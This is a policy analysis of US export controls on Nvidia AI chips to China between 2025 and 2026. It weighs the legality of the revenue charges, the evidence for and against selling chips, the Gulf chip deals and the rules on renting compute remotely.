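1. A charge on exports is a tax if the government sets it by the value of the goods and not by the cost of a service to the exporter. The Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo for this reason in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998).
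2. Fifteen percent of revenue varies with the value of the chips and pays for no service.
3. The payment is therefore a tax on exports, which neither Congress nor the President may impose.

Nvidia's agreement to pay is a weak defense of the payments, because the company could not lawfully sell the chips without the government's permission. A better defense is that the Constitution's ban on taxing goods "exported from any State" may not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. That defense is unavailable for the H200, which has to be shipped from the United States.

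The second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. If officials would grant an H20 licence only to a company that promised 15 percent of its later sales, the promise looks like a fee for considering the application. The government could answer that it was taking a share of sales and charging nothing for the application. But Congress wrote the ban broadly, and the distinction would matter little to a company that had to agree to the share before it got a licence.

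The January tariff gives the government a much stronger answer to both objections. The customs service collects the duty when the chip arrives, so it is formally a tax on imports rather than a licence fee. The President also has statutory authority over imports. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that section 232 allowed the President to charge fees on imported oil.

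A challenger could reply that the duty, whatever its form, is meant to tax exports. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court interpreted the constitutional ban as covering duties imposed on goods because they are exported or intended for export. An H200 sent to a data centre in Shanghai is taxed at 25 percent, while one sent to a data centre in Texas is exempt. But the duty would also apply to a covered chip that stayed in the United States for a non-exempt use, so export is not strictly what triggers it. The government has the better formal argument, but the exemptions are so wide that a court might look past the form. Nvidia, the company best placed to sue, has had little reason to challenge an arrangement that opened a market to it.

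### Is the policy incoherent and unenforceable?

In a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, former White House technology official Chris McGuire called the January policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable.

The list of approved buyers appears inconsistent with the conditions' aim of keeping the chips from the Chinese military. By May, BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Defense Department has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military, Broadband Breakfast reports. The approvals did not necessarily break the rule, because the Defense Department's list is separate from the definition of a military user that BIS applies.

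The criticism about enforcement is most convincing for conditions that a buyer has to meet inside China. If a Chinese cloud company let a weapons laboratory rent its H200s, the best evidence would be in the company's own records. The criticism is much less convincing for the cap and the laboratory tests, which American officials can check in the United States.

In response to scrutiny of the licences, a BIS spokesperson pointed to the "significant additional national security-related requirements" that applicants must meet. Nvidia said that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that the companies requested, which suggests that it reviewed the applications critically, although the companies may have asked for more than they expected to get. BIS also keeps some power over buyers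 after a sale because it can refuse the next licence to a company that breaks its promises, a threat that matters most to buyers that expect to want more American chips.

Reports of how BIS handled the applications weaken this defence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler, the bureau's head, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Those departments could appeal, but the case for discretionary review depends on officials being free to refuse, and pressure from the bureau's head would make refusals less likely.

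### Chips and rare earths in the trade talks

*Rare earths* are metals used in the strong magnets in cars, aircraft, missiles and other products. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, as China and the United States raised tariffs on each other, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Within weeks, foreign manufacturers were short of magnets. The United States also restricted exports of the H20 that April, so each government was now controlling exports that the other country's industries wanted.

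After the H20 reversal in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London. If so, the restriction may have helped American carmakers and weapons manufacturers get the magnets they needed, which is a security benefit. But Beijing also learned that it could win relief from a chip control by withholding something the United States needed.

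In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. The White House did not list H200 sales among the published terms, but Trump announced them less than six weeks later. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, calls the arrangement a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing. The sequence suggests that chips were part of the bargaining, but it does not show what China gave for them. Huang's months of lobbying could also explain the decision.

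Because the suspensions lasted one year, both governments entered their 2026 talks with restrictions they could reimpose. The bargaining could also discourage enforcement. In November, Lutnick reportedly warned that action against companies suspected of passing chips to China would start a trade war. On November 20, after returning from Asia with Trump, Bessent said that the "proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, Broadband Breakfast reports. That same week, the administration tightened its rules on remote access to newer ones.

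### What Nvidia had shipped, and what the government had earned

Nvidia delivered far fewer H200s to China than the United States approved. On July 14, 2026, two months after the 879,868 approvals, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that the statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. By mid-August, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

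By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was limiting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, published by AsiaOne. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached the country.

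On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. She said it was no longer shipping them but, according to AsiaOne, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

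The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. If $2.4 billion paid for 600,000 chips, each cost $4,000. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a source quoted in AsiaOne. Even the earlier price comes to more than $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, so $2.4 billion would have bought fewer than 70,000 chips. If Kessler was right about exports up to July, earlier sales can explain little of the gap. The stockpile may be smaller than the two sources believed, or it may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold or that came through other channels.

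The government's income is uncertain for the same reason. If the 25 percent duty applied to the full $2.4 billion, Nvidia owed $600 million. The actual amount could differ because customs officers assess duty on the value declared when a chip enters the United States, and that value may be lower than the price the Chinese buyer pays. News reports on the sales give no total for duty collected.

Even $2.4 billion was small for Nvidia, which in August had forecast revenue of about $108 billion for that quarter without assuming any data-centre computing sales to China (NVIDIA). Chinese demand for its less powerful products was much larger. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them all, the cards will bring in more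 than 14 times as much as the licensed sales that Kress reported.

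## The arguments for and against selling advanced chips to a rival

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in 2026 were small compared with its total revenue, but the dispute over them raises the broader question of whether a country that leads in AI hardware gains or loses by selling it to a rival. Both sides in Washington want to preserve an American lead over China, but they disagree about what produces that lead. Evidence can settle some of this disagreement.

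### The case for selling

The best-known advocate of selling is Jensen Huang, who has since stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, have defended sales on related grounds. In its best form, the argument is:

1. American chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so revenue from China helps them to stay ahead.
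2. Chinese developers who build on American chips and software come to depend on them, which gives the United States influence over China's AI industry.
3. Refusing to sell leads Chinese companies and officials to develop substitutes sooner.
4. The chips on offer are older than the ones American companies use, so they add little danger.

The United States is therefore better off selling older chips under licence than refusing to sell them. The claims about research, dependence and substitutes each describe a benefit of selling, and any one of them, if true, would justify the sales as long as the benefit outweighs the danger.

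### What lost sales do to American research

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures what export controls cost American suppliers. It examines 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 American suppliers, in which BIS put a supplier's Chinese customer on one of its restricted lists. In the 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than standard models of the stock market predicted. The average loss in market value was $857 million per company, or about $130 billion in all.

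Crosignani and colleagues then compared the affected suppliers with companies of similar size and industry that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists. Over the following three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment fell 6.6 percent. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps fearing that those customers would pass goods on or be listed next. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

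Controls therefore reduce American companies' sales and jobs, but it is less clear whether they also reduce research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, such as on buildings and equipment, but did not measure research spending. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on competition in AI, cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that found no harm to innovation across thirty companies. Both studies mostly cover years before the AI boom, when a supplier that lost a Chinese customer had fewer other buyers waiting.

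Nvidia is a poor example of export controls reducing research spending. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge and expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter, according to a summary of its earnings call by Alpha Spread, an investment data site. Paoli (2025) reported in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* that the company sold no H20s to customers based in China in that next quarter. Yet its research spending rose from $12.9 billion to $18.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to its annual results (Nvidia, 2026). It spent more than twice as much, $40.1 billion, on share buybacks. In the next six months, it spent $13.4 billion on research, up from $8.3 billion a year earlier, and $39 billion on buybacks, according to its August quarterly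 report (Nvidia, 2026).

Nvidia has enough spare cash to pay for more research without Chinese customers. The news report *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* put its potential AI chip sales to China at up to $50 billion over a year. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia spent about 7.5 cents of each dollar of revenue on research. At that rate, $50 billion in sales would pay for $3.8 billion of research a year, about a seventh of what Nvidia now spends. Nvidia also has to keep up with competitors at home. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have narrowed its performance lead.

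The research argument is more persuasive for smaller suppliers with less cash and fewer alternative customers. Another version, which does not depend on Nvidia's finances, is that money Chinese customers cannot spend on American chips will pay for research at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. How much that matters depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

### Dependence on American chips and software

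Developers usually program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own software platform. They learn it, write tools for it and tune their models to it, so a laboratory that switches to Huawei's chips has to rework much of its code. Advocates of selling hope that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will not switch.

The choice could also affect customers outside China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American researchers engaged with openly released Chinese models at about the same rate as Chinese researchers did. If those models came to run best on Huawei's chips, Huawei might win customers in other countries too.

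Critics reply that the dependence is temporary. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that chips are a one-off purchase, unlike electricity, whose supplier can raise the price or cut it off. It also argues that Chinese developers can use CUDA today and add domestic software later. American laboratories are already reducing their reliance on Nvidia. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points to software that runs on several makers' chips and to Huawei's work to make CUDA run on chips other than Nvidia's. It recommends renting computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips, because the provider can end their access.

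Switching costs do not by themselves give Washington influence. Chips already in China keep working whatever American officials later decide. The United States could threaten only to stop future sales and support, and the threat would be credible only if officials were prepared to carry it out. But a credible threat would give Chinese companies the reason to switch that selling them chips was meant to remove.

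China can also end the dependence from its side. Beijing has barred Chinese companies from buying two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, but has left open the possibility of buying more advanced ones that China cannot yet match, according to the Washington Examiner. Lawfare, a national security journal, says China is both approving and throttling imports of the disputed chips. Chinese companies want American hardware in the short run, but Beijing is deciding how dependent they become by allowing in the chips that help most and protecting its own industry from the rest.

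Some advocates of chip sales also weaken their own argument about dependence. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* reports that they claim Chinese chips already match American ones, but also that the United States must keep selling to keep China "addicted". If Chinese chips were as good, Chinese developers would have much less reason to keep relying on American ones.

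### Whether refusal speeds up Chinese substitutes

There is fairly good evidence that controls redirect Chinese demand. Crosignani and colleagues found that companies on the US lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, while their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers outside the United States earned more from them. Chinese companies, for example, bought more chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands for years, until the Dutch government restricted those sales as well.

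Jin and colleagues found a similar shift in software. They tracked forks of language-model projects, which are copies that developers make of public software to change it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for China-associated projects and by 0.012 for US-associated ones. The difference was largest around chip controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also focused relatively more on methods that need less compute, such as compressing models. This is an association, and other events could have contributed to it. China was already promoting open-source AI before the chip controls began.

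None of this shows that selling chips would stop China's search for substitutes. China's five-year plans had made technological self-reliance a national priority before October 2022, as Jin and colleagues note. When Washington offered more chips, Beijing kept pursuing that goal by limiting imports of the H20 and the H200. Those limits do support one part of the case for selling, because officials would have little reason to keep Nvidia's chips out unless they thought imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Advocates are probably right that sales would have this effect, but the Chinese government can prevent it by restricting imports.

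How much selling chips to China would hold back Chinese chipmakers depends partly on whether they lack customers or the capacity to make more chips. If Huawei already sells everything it can produce, an Nvidia H200 sold in China adds to the country's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. If Huawei has unsold chips, the H200 may displace one of them and reduce the money Huawei has for research. The argument that sales would weaken Huawei requires it to have unsold chips, but most estimates of its output suggest that it sells all it can make.

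### How much danger an older chip adds

The H200 is old by American standards. *We Won't Outcompete China by Keeping US Tech Small* (2026), a RealClearMarkets opinion article in favour of selling the chip, stresses that it is slower than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but concedes that it outperforms anything Chinese companies make. That concession weakens the article's case, because the danger depends on what a buyer could otherwise get, not on what Americans have.

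The number of chips sold matters as well as the speed of each one. If all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 were H200s, their combined processing performance would equal that of about 387,000 B200s, which the January policy excludes. Connecting many older chips is less efficient than using fewer new ones and takes more electricity, but it can still support large training runs.

The case for selling grows stronger over time if the export limit stays fixed, because the permitted chips fall further behind the best ones. If chips keep improving at the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's best chip will go from 3.54 times the performance of the H200 to more than 7 times in under a year and a half. But the limit has not stayed fixed in the past, and a seller whose permitted chips become outdated will ask officials to raise it.

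### The case for denial

Ben Buchanan, later an adviser on AI in the Biden White House, argued that compute gave the United States an unusually lasting advantage because a few companies make the most advanced chips and governments can control where they go, as Gupta and Reddie recount. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Chris McGuire, the former White House official who called the January policy incoherent, also favour strict controls. Their case, at its strongest, is:

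1. The supply of compute limits what Chinese laboratories can train and how many users they can serve.
2. Advanced chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is one that an American or allied customer cannot use.
3. Chinese factories cannot make up the difference soon.
4. Nobody can reliably separate civilian from military uses once the chips are in China.

The argument for refusing to sell is that it slows a military rival and leaves more compute for the United States and its allies. This depends on Chinese laboratories needing the chips. It could hold even without a shortage, because refusing to sell might be worthwhile even if no American wanted the chips.

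### What compute limits

The clearest recent evidence comes from two Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.AI missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and new US restrictions on remote access to chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

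Doubling the time between releases would let Moonshot fall further behind American companies. If each new Moonshot model arrives seven months behind the best American one and American companies keep improving at the same pace, a six-month release cycle would leave the newest Moonshot model 13 months behind just before its replacement arrives, compared with 19 months for a 12-month cycle.

These reports are limited as evidence because they come from unnamed people describing what they expect, and because Moonshot might gain from a gloomy forecast, for instance by persuading Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips. A second cause was that OpenAI and Anthropic had been getting better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. One of the Business Times' sources said those safeguards partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5, which began before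 the new chip rule took effect.

Engineers can also get more out of the compute they have. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. DeepSeek is the best-known earlier case. But American laboratories can also use more efficient methods, particularly when Chinese developers publish them, and among laboratories with equally good methods, the one with more chips will usually do better.

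Compute also limits how widely a country can use a model after training it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, regards this limit as a large part of what successful controls would achieve. A Chinese company's model could match an American one on a test, but the company could still have too few chips to run its model for hundreds of millions of people, or for thousands of automated agents working all day.

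### Scarcity

Nvidia is preparing for demand to keep growing. Its commitments to buy supplies have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. In the same filing, Nvidia forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion next quarter even without Chinese data-centre sales, so other customers are evidently making up for the lost Chinese demand.

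Rental prices are a more direct test of the scarcity argument. The Business Times reports that renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on November 24, a fall of 7 percent. The US rule on remote access took effect in between, and Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall is roughly consistent with the scarcity argument, which holds that when Chinese tenants leave, others can rent the chips for less. But new supply could also have caused the fall, and continued falls would mean that chips were becoming less scarce.

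One argument for selling chips to China is that the revenue funds American research. This argument is weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia loses almost no revenue if it can sell the same chips to other customers at a similar price. In late 2026, the argument was stronger for older H200s already in stock than for the newest chips, which were scarcer.

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act in Congress proposed to deal with scarcity by making companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied hard against such rules, perhaps because it expected to lose sales, but there were other reasons to object. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the bill's definition of a backlog was ambiguous, that regulators could second-guess a company's delivery estimates, and that the bill would favour foreign competitors.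 The January rule's certification on American orders is a milder version of the bill's requirement.

### Chinese factories and the timing of AI

*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Huawei will make only about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, with less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. It attributes this to dependence on other countries for lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon, and to the inefficiency of making AI chips with older tools. McGuire makes a similar case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, disputing Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind".

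The percentage is rough. It implies that American companies produce as much computing capacity as 75 million of Huawei's chips, so it depends heavily on how one compares chips of different speeds. It also leaves out Huawei's older chips and other Chinese makers such as Cambricon. But even if the true figure were five times higher, Chinese production would be about 5 percent of American companies' output.

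China's share of the world's installed compute is larger than its share of production, because Chinese companies have bought many American chips. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, and China had about 15 percent. The catalogue covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total and probably missed some Chinese machines that were kept secret. It also counted computers by location, so a cluster in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would not count as Chinese.

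Chinese chipmakers were nonetheless starting to catch up with Nvidia's weaker products by August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, and Nvidia warned investors that it might be shut out of China's data-centre market if it could not make a competitive chip that the US government would approve. The two camps' claims about substitutes can both be true, because denying China advanced chips can speed up this progress and still leave Chinese factories far behind for years.

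The two sides disagree about timing, as ICLE explains. If AI is likely to transform economies and armed forces within two or three years, limiting China's compute during those years could be decisive, and Huawei becoming stronger later would matter little. If the transformation takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own supply by then. Suppose controls brought Chinese self-sufficiency forward from 2038 to 2035. Someone who expected the most important advances before 2030 would accept that in return for limiting China's compute now, while someone who expected them around 2036 would not. Recent gains in AI capability support the shorter forecasts, but having a better model sooner does not necessarily bring a lasting military advantage.

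### Civilian and military uses

Most people accept that officials struggle to separate civilian from military computing in China, but they disagree about what this implies for export policy. A ban on the fastest chips does little to limit the small military systems that Gupta and Reddie describe. They also note that Chinese companies trained leading models on chips that complied with the export rules.

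Large models also have military uses, though. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said that Anthropic's Mythos model had highlighted both the risks and the opportunities of the most advanced AI in fields such as cyber operations. A model trained to write and repair software may also find ways to break into it. Gupta and Reddie's own definition of weaponisation covers a system that can produce attacks on previously unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended. By that standard, a large training run may be dangerous whether the buyer is civilian or military.

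The claim that the uses are inseparable therefore supports limits on the large amounts of compute that the most capable models need, but it does little to show that chip controls can keep AI out of Chinese weapons in general.

### The seller's interest and the country's

Nvidia's interest in selling chips only partly overlaps with the American national interest. The company receives the profit from a sale, while the public and the armed forces bear most of the risk that the chips will strengthen a rival, so Nvidia can rationally favour a sale that leaves the country worse off. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* compares the hope of "addicting" China to American chips with arguments that business leaders made decades ago, before the United States lost its lead in other industries. Oren Cass of American Compass told Congress that the decision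 should not rest on executives' belief that they can win in China or on investors' wish for quick profits.

One way to separate the national interest from Nvidia's is to ask whether an argument for selling still works if Nvidia's profit is ignored. Revenue from the sales would benefit the country if it paid for extra research that keeps American chips ahead, but share buybacks mainly benefit shareholders. Loyal Chinese customers bring Nvidia repeat orders, but they help the country only if Washington can use their loyalty. Slowing Huawei benefits both Nvidia and the country, so the argument about substitutes depends least on Nvidia's interests.

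The costs of controls should also be judged by their effect on the country as a whole. The $130 billion that suppliers lost in market value doesn't measure that effect. It fell on shareholders, some of them foreign. Ordinary savers bore part of the loss. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns. In economic theory, such losses can be worthwhile. The paper cites one model in which restrictions can be the best policy for a dominant country even if they destroy some value for its companies, and another in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could raise welfare at home.

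Supporters of denying advanced chips to China have private interests too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and the compute it buys would probably cost more if Chinese companies could bid freely for chips. Neither these interests nor Nvidia's potential profits are evidence against the arguments Amodei and Huang make. But officials who discount one company's account of the national interest should be equally careful with the other's.

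### Whether the controls failed or leaked

After four years of chip controls, Chinese models remain close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that major Chinese advances had narrowed the gap. But by late November, after the new US restrictions, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

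Critics of controls see a small gap between American and Chinese AI as proof that the policy failed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Brookings' argument, made after DeepSeek's success, that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute better. Supporters answer that Chinese laboratories have had too many American chips for anyone to judge whether controls work. Feith told the Senate that smuggling and loopholes appeared to have let vast quantities of advanced American technology reach China. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accused Washington of knowingly protecting such loopholes.

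DeepSeek's models are weaker evidence for critics of export controls than they seem, because the company used Nvidia's H800, a slightly restricted American chip. Its success doesn't show what Chinese engineers can do without American chips. But the models are also weak evidence that better enforcement would have worked. Nvidia sold the H800 legally, and renting chips in overseas data centres was largely legal until November 2026. Stricter enforcement could have stopped smuggling, but stopping these sales and rentals required different rules.

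Supporters of controls also disagree about how many chips got past them. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that smuggling proves that controls work, because smuggled chips arrive without warranties and in small, irregular lots unsuited to large-scale training. If Feith is right that "vast quantities" got through, that argument is much weaker. If supporters can explain every Chinese success by an unmeasured leak, no result could count against their case.

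The November 2026 rule on remote access offers a better test, because it affects some Chinese laboratories much more than others. Researchers could compare developers that relied on overseas data centres with developers that had enough chips at home, over the next two or three releases. Safeguards against distillation affect both groups, so a delay common to both would say little about chips. Three results would be informative:

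- **Only the laboratories that lost overseas compute fall behind, and they stay behind.** American chips were sustaining their progress, and earlier controls would have had more effect if they had covered the same access.
- **Neither group falls further behind, although the overseas access has really ended.** Compute was not the main limit, and the critics are right that denial achieves little.
- **The affected laboratories fall behind but recover within a release or two on Chinese chips or with more efficient methods.** Denial buys time, and the length of the delay shows how much.

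The comparison will work only if researchers can find out where each laboratory trained its models and whether its access ended. With releases six to 12 months apart, a clear answer will probably not come before late 2027. If the laboratories rent American chips through other companies or in countries where enforcement is weak, their continued progress will again fit both explanations.

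## Chips and rented computing in third countries

The November 2026 rule on remote access concerns chips that never enter China. American officials want the rest of the world to build its AI on American technology and pay American companies for it, so they want to spread that technology as widely as possible while keeping it from China. These aims conflict in countries that do business with both the United States and China. For example, an Nvidia server in Malaysia is an American export and a sale that Huawei did not make, but its main user may be a company in Beijing.

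In January 2025, the US planned to ration chips around the world. It then shifted to allowing sales with few limits, and by November 2026 it had moved partway back toward rationing.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule to serve both aims. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and that the technology not move offshore. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, spoke of "responsible diffusion" in the BIS announcement.

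The rule divided the world into three tiers, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists:

- **Tier 1:** the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
- **Tier 2:** every country outside the other two tiers, such as Poland, Switzerland, India, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips.
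- **Tier 3:** China, Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, which would still get almost none.

Two exceptions softened the quotas. A buyer could import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That is about 1,700 H200s. Cloud companies from Tier 1 countries could also apply for a standing authorisation to build data centres abroad. According to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile, they could place up to 25 percent of their AI computing power outside Tier 1, and those chips did not count against the host country's quota. A Tier 2 country could therefore get a lot of American computing power, but most of it would be in data centres run by companies that the US government trusted.

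The rule offended many governments. It put Poland and Switzerland in the same tier as countries with much weaker ties to the United States. Nvidia also campaigned against the quotas. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a company that researches trade risks, BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Kharon concluded from the bureau's new guidance that officials were now focusing more narrowly on China's own access.

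The replacement took 18 months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the dispute, cites a former Biden official who considers the decision not to enforce the rule more important than any chip sale to China. The official's evidence is that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are importing some $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. At $50,000 each, that would be 1.6 million chips, while the three countries' quotas together would have allowed about 150,000 of the H100's class. This comparison overstates what the rule would have stopped, because authorised cloud companies could have installed more chips beyond the quotas, and some chips that enter Singapore go on to other countries. But local companies could hardly have bought chips on anything like the present scale.

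### The Gulf agreements and the export programme

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the same week that his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE agreed on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, enough for several million chips. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Nvidia also agreed to supply Humain, a new state-backed Saudi company, with 18,000 chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years.

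Exports of advanced chips to both countries had required licences since 2023, so the agreements did not themselves release any chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as a single B300, each company's maximum purchase comes to about 1.96 billion TPP, two and a half times the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a whole Tier 2 country.

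Supporters of the agreements say that the Gulf states have money and energy to spare, and would otherwise have turned to Chinese suppliers. The UAE also promised to align its security rules with American ones and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Critics answer that G42 worked closely with Huawei until American officials pressed it to stop, and that the security of chips abroad depends on the host government keeping its promises. The Biden White House had warned against offshoring the technology for a similar reason. But because these sales need a licence, American officials can at least withhold the next shipment if a buyer breaks its promises, a power they lacked over most sales to Malaysia.

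In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of AI technology. Each package combines chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the government supports the ones it chooses with diplomacy and public finance. Switching to a Chinese supplier later would be harder for a country that adopts a whole package than for one that only buys chips.

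The programme extends the Commerce Department's dual role, because one part of the department promotes the packages and another, BIS, decides whether the chips in them can be exported. The order requires packages to comply with export controls, so since November 2026 a package for an Indonesian or Brazilian company has needed a licence for its most advanced chips.

### How a Chinese company could rent what it could not buy

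Remote access let Chinese companies use some of the chips that the United States was spreading around the world. Until November 2026 it worked as follows:

1. A cloud company without a Chinese parent, for example one based in Malaysia, bought servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. BIS did not require a licence for such a sale to Malaysia.
2. The cloud company installed the servers in a local data centre and remained their owner.
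3. A Chinese developer rented them, sent its code and data over the network, and trained a model.
4. The developer copied the finished model to China, or left it on the rented servers to answer users' questions.

The developer could not lawfully have bought the same B300 for use in China. But export controls covered the delivery of hardware, and nobody had delivered any to a Chinese company. BIS had advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not in itself an export. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to change this. He told Congress that physical controls allow China to "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

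Since November 2023, chips for a company headquartered in China, or with a parent there, have needed a licence even when the seller delivers them elsewhere. Exporters were unsure whether this requirement had survived the collapse of the Diffusion Rule until guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed on May 31 that it had, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, therefore needed a licence to buy B300s for its subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to rent them from a Malaysian company. The guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop serving such customers.

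The customer's purpose could matter too. BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

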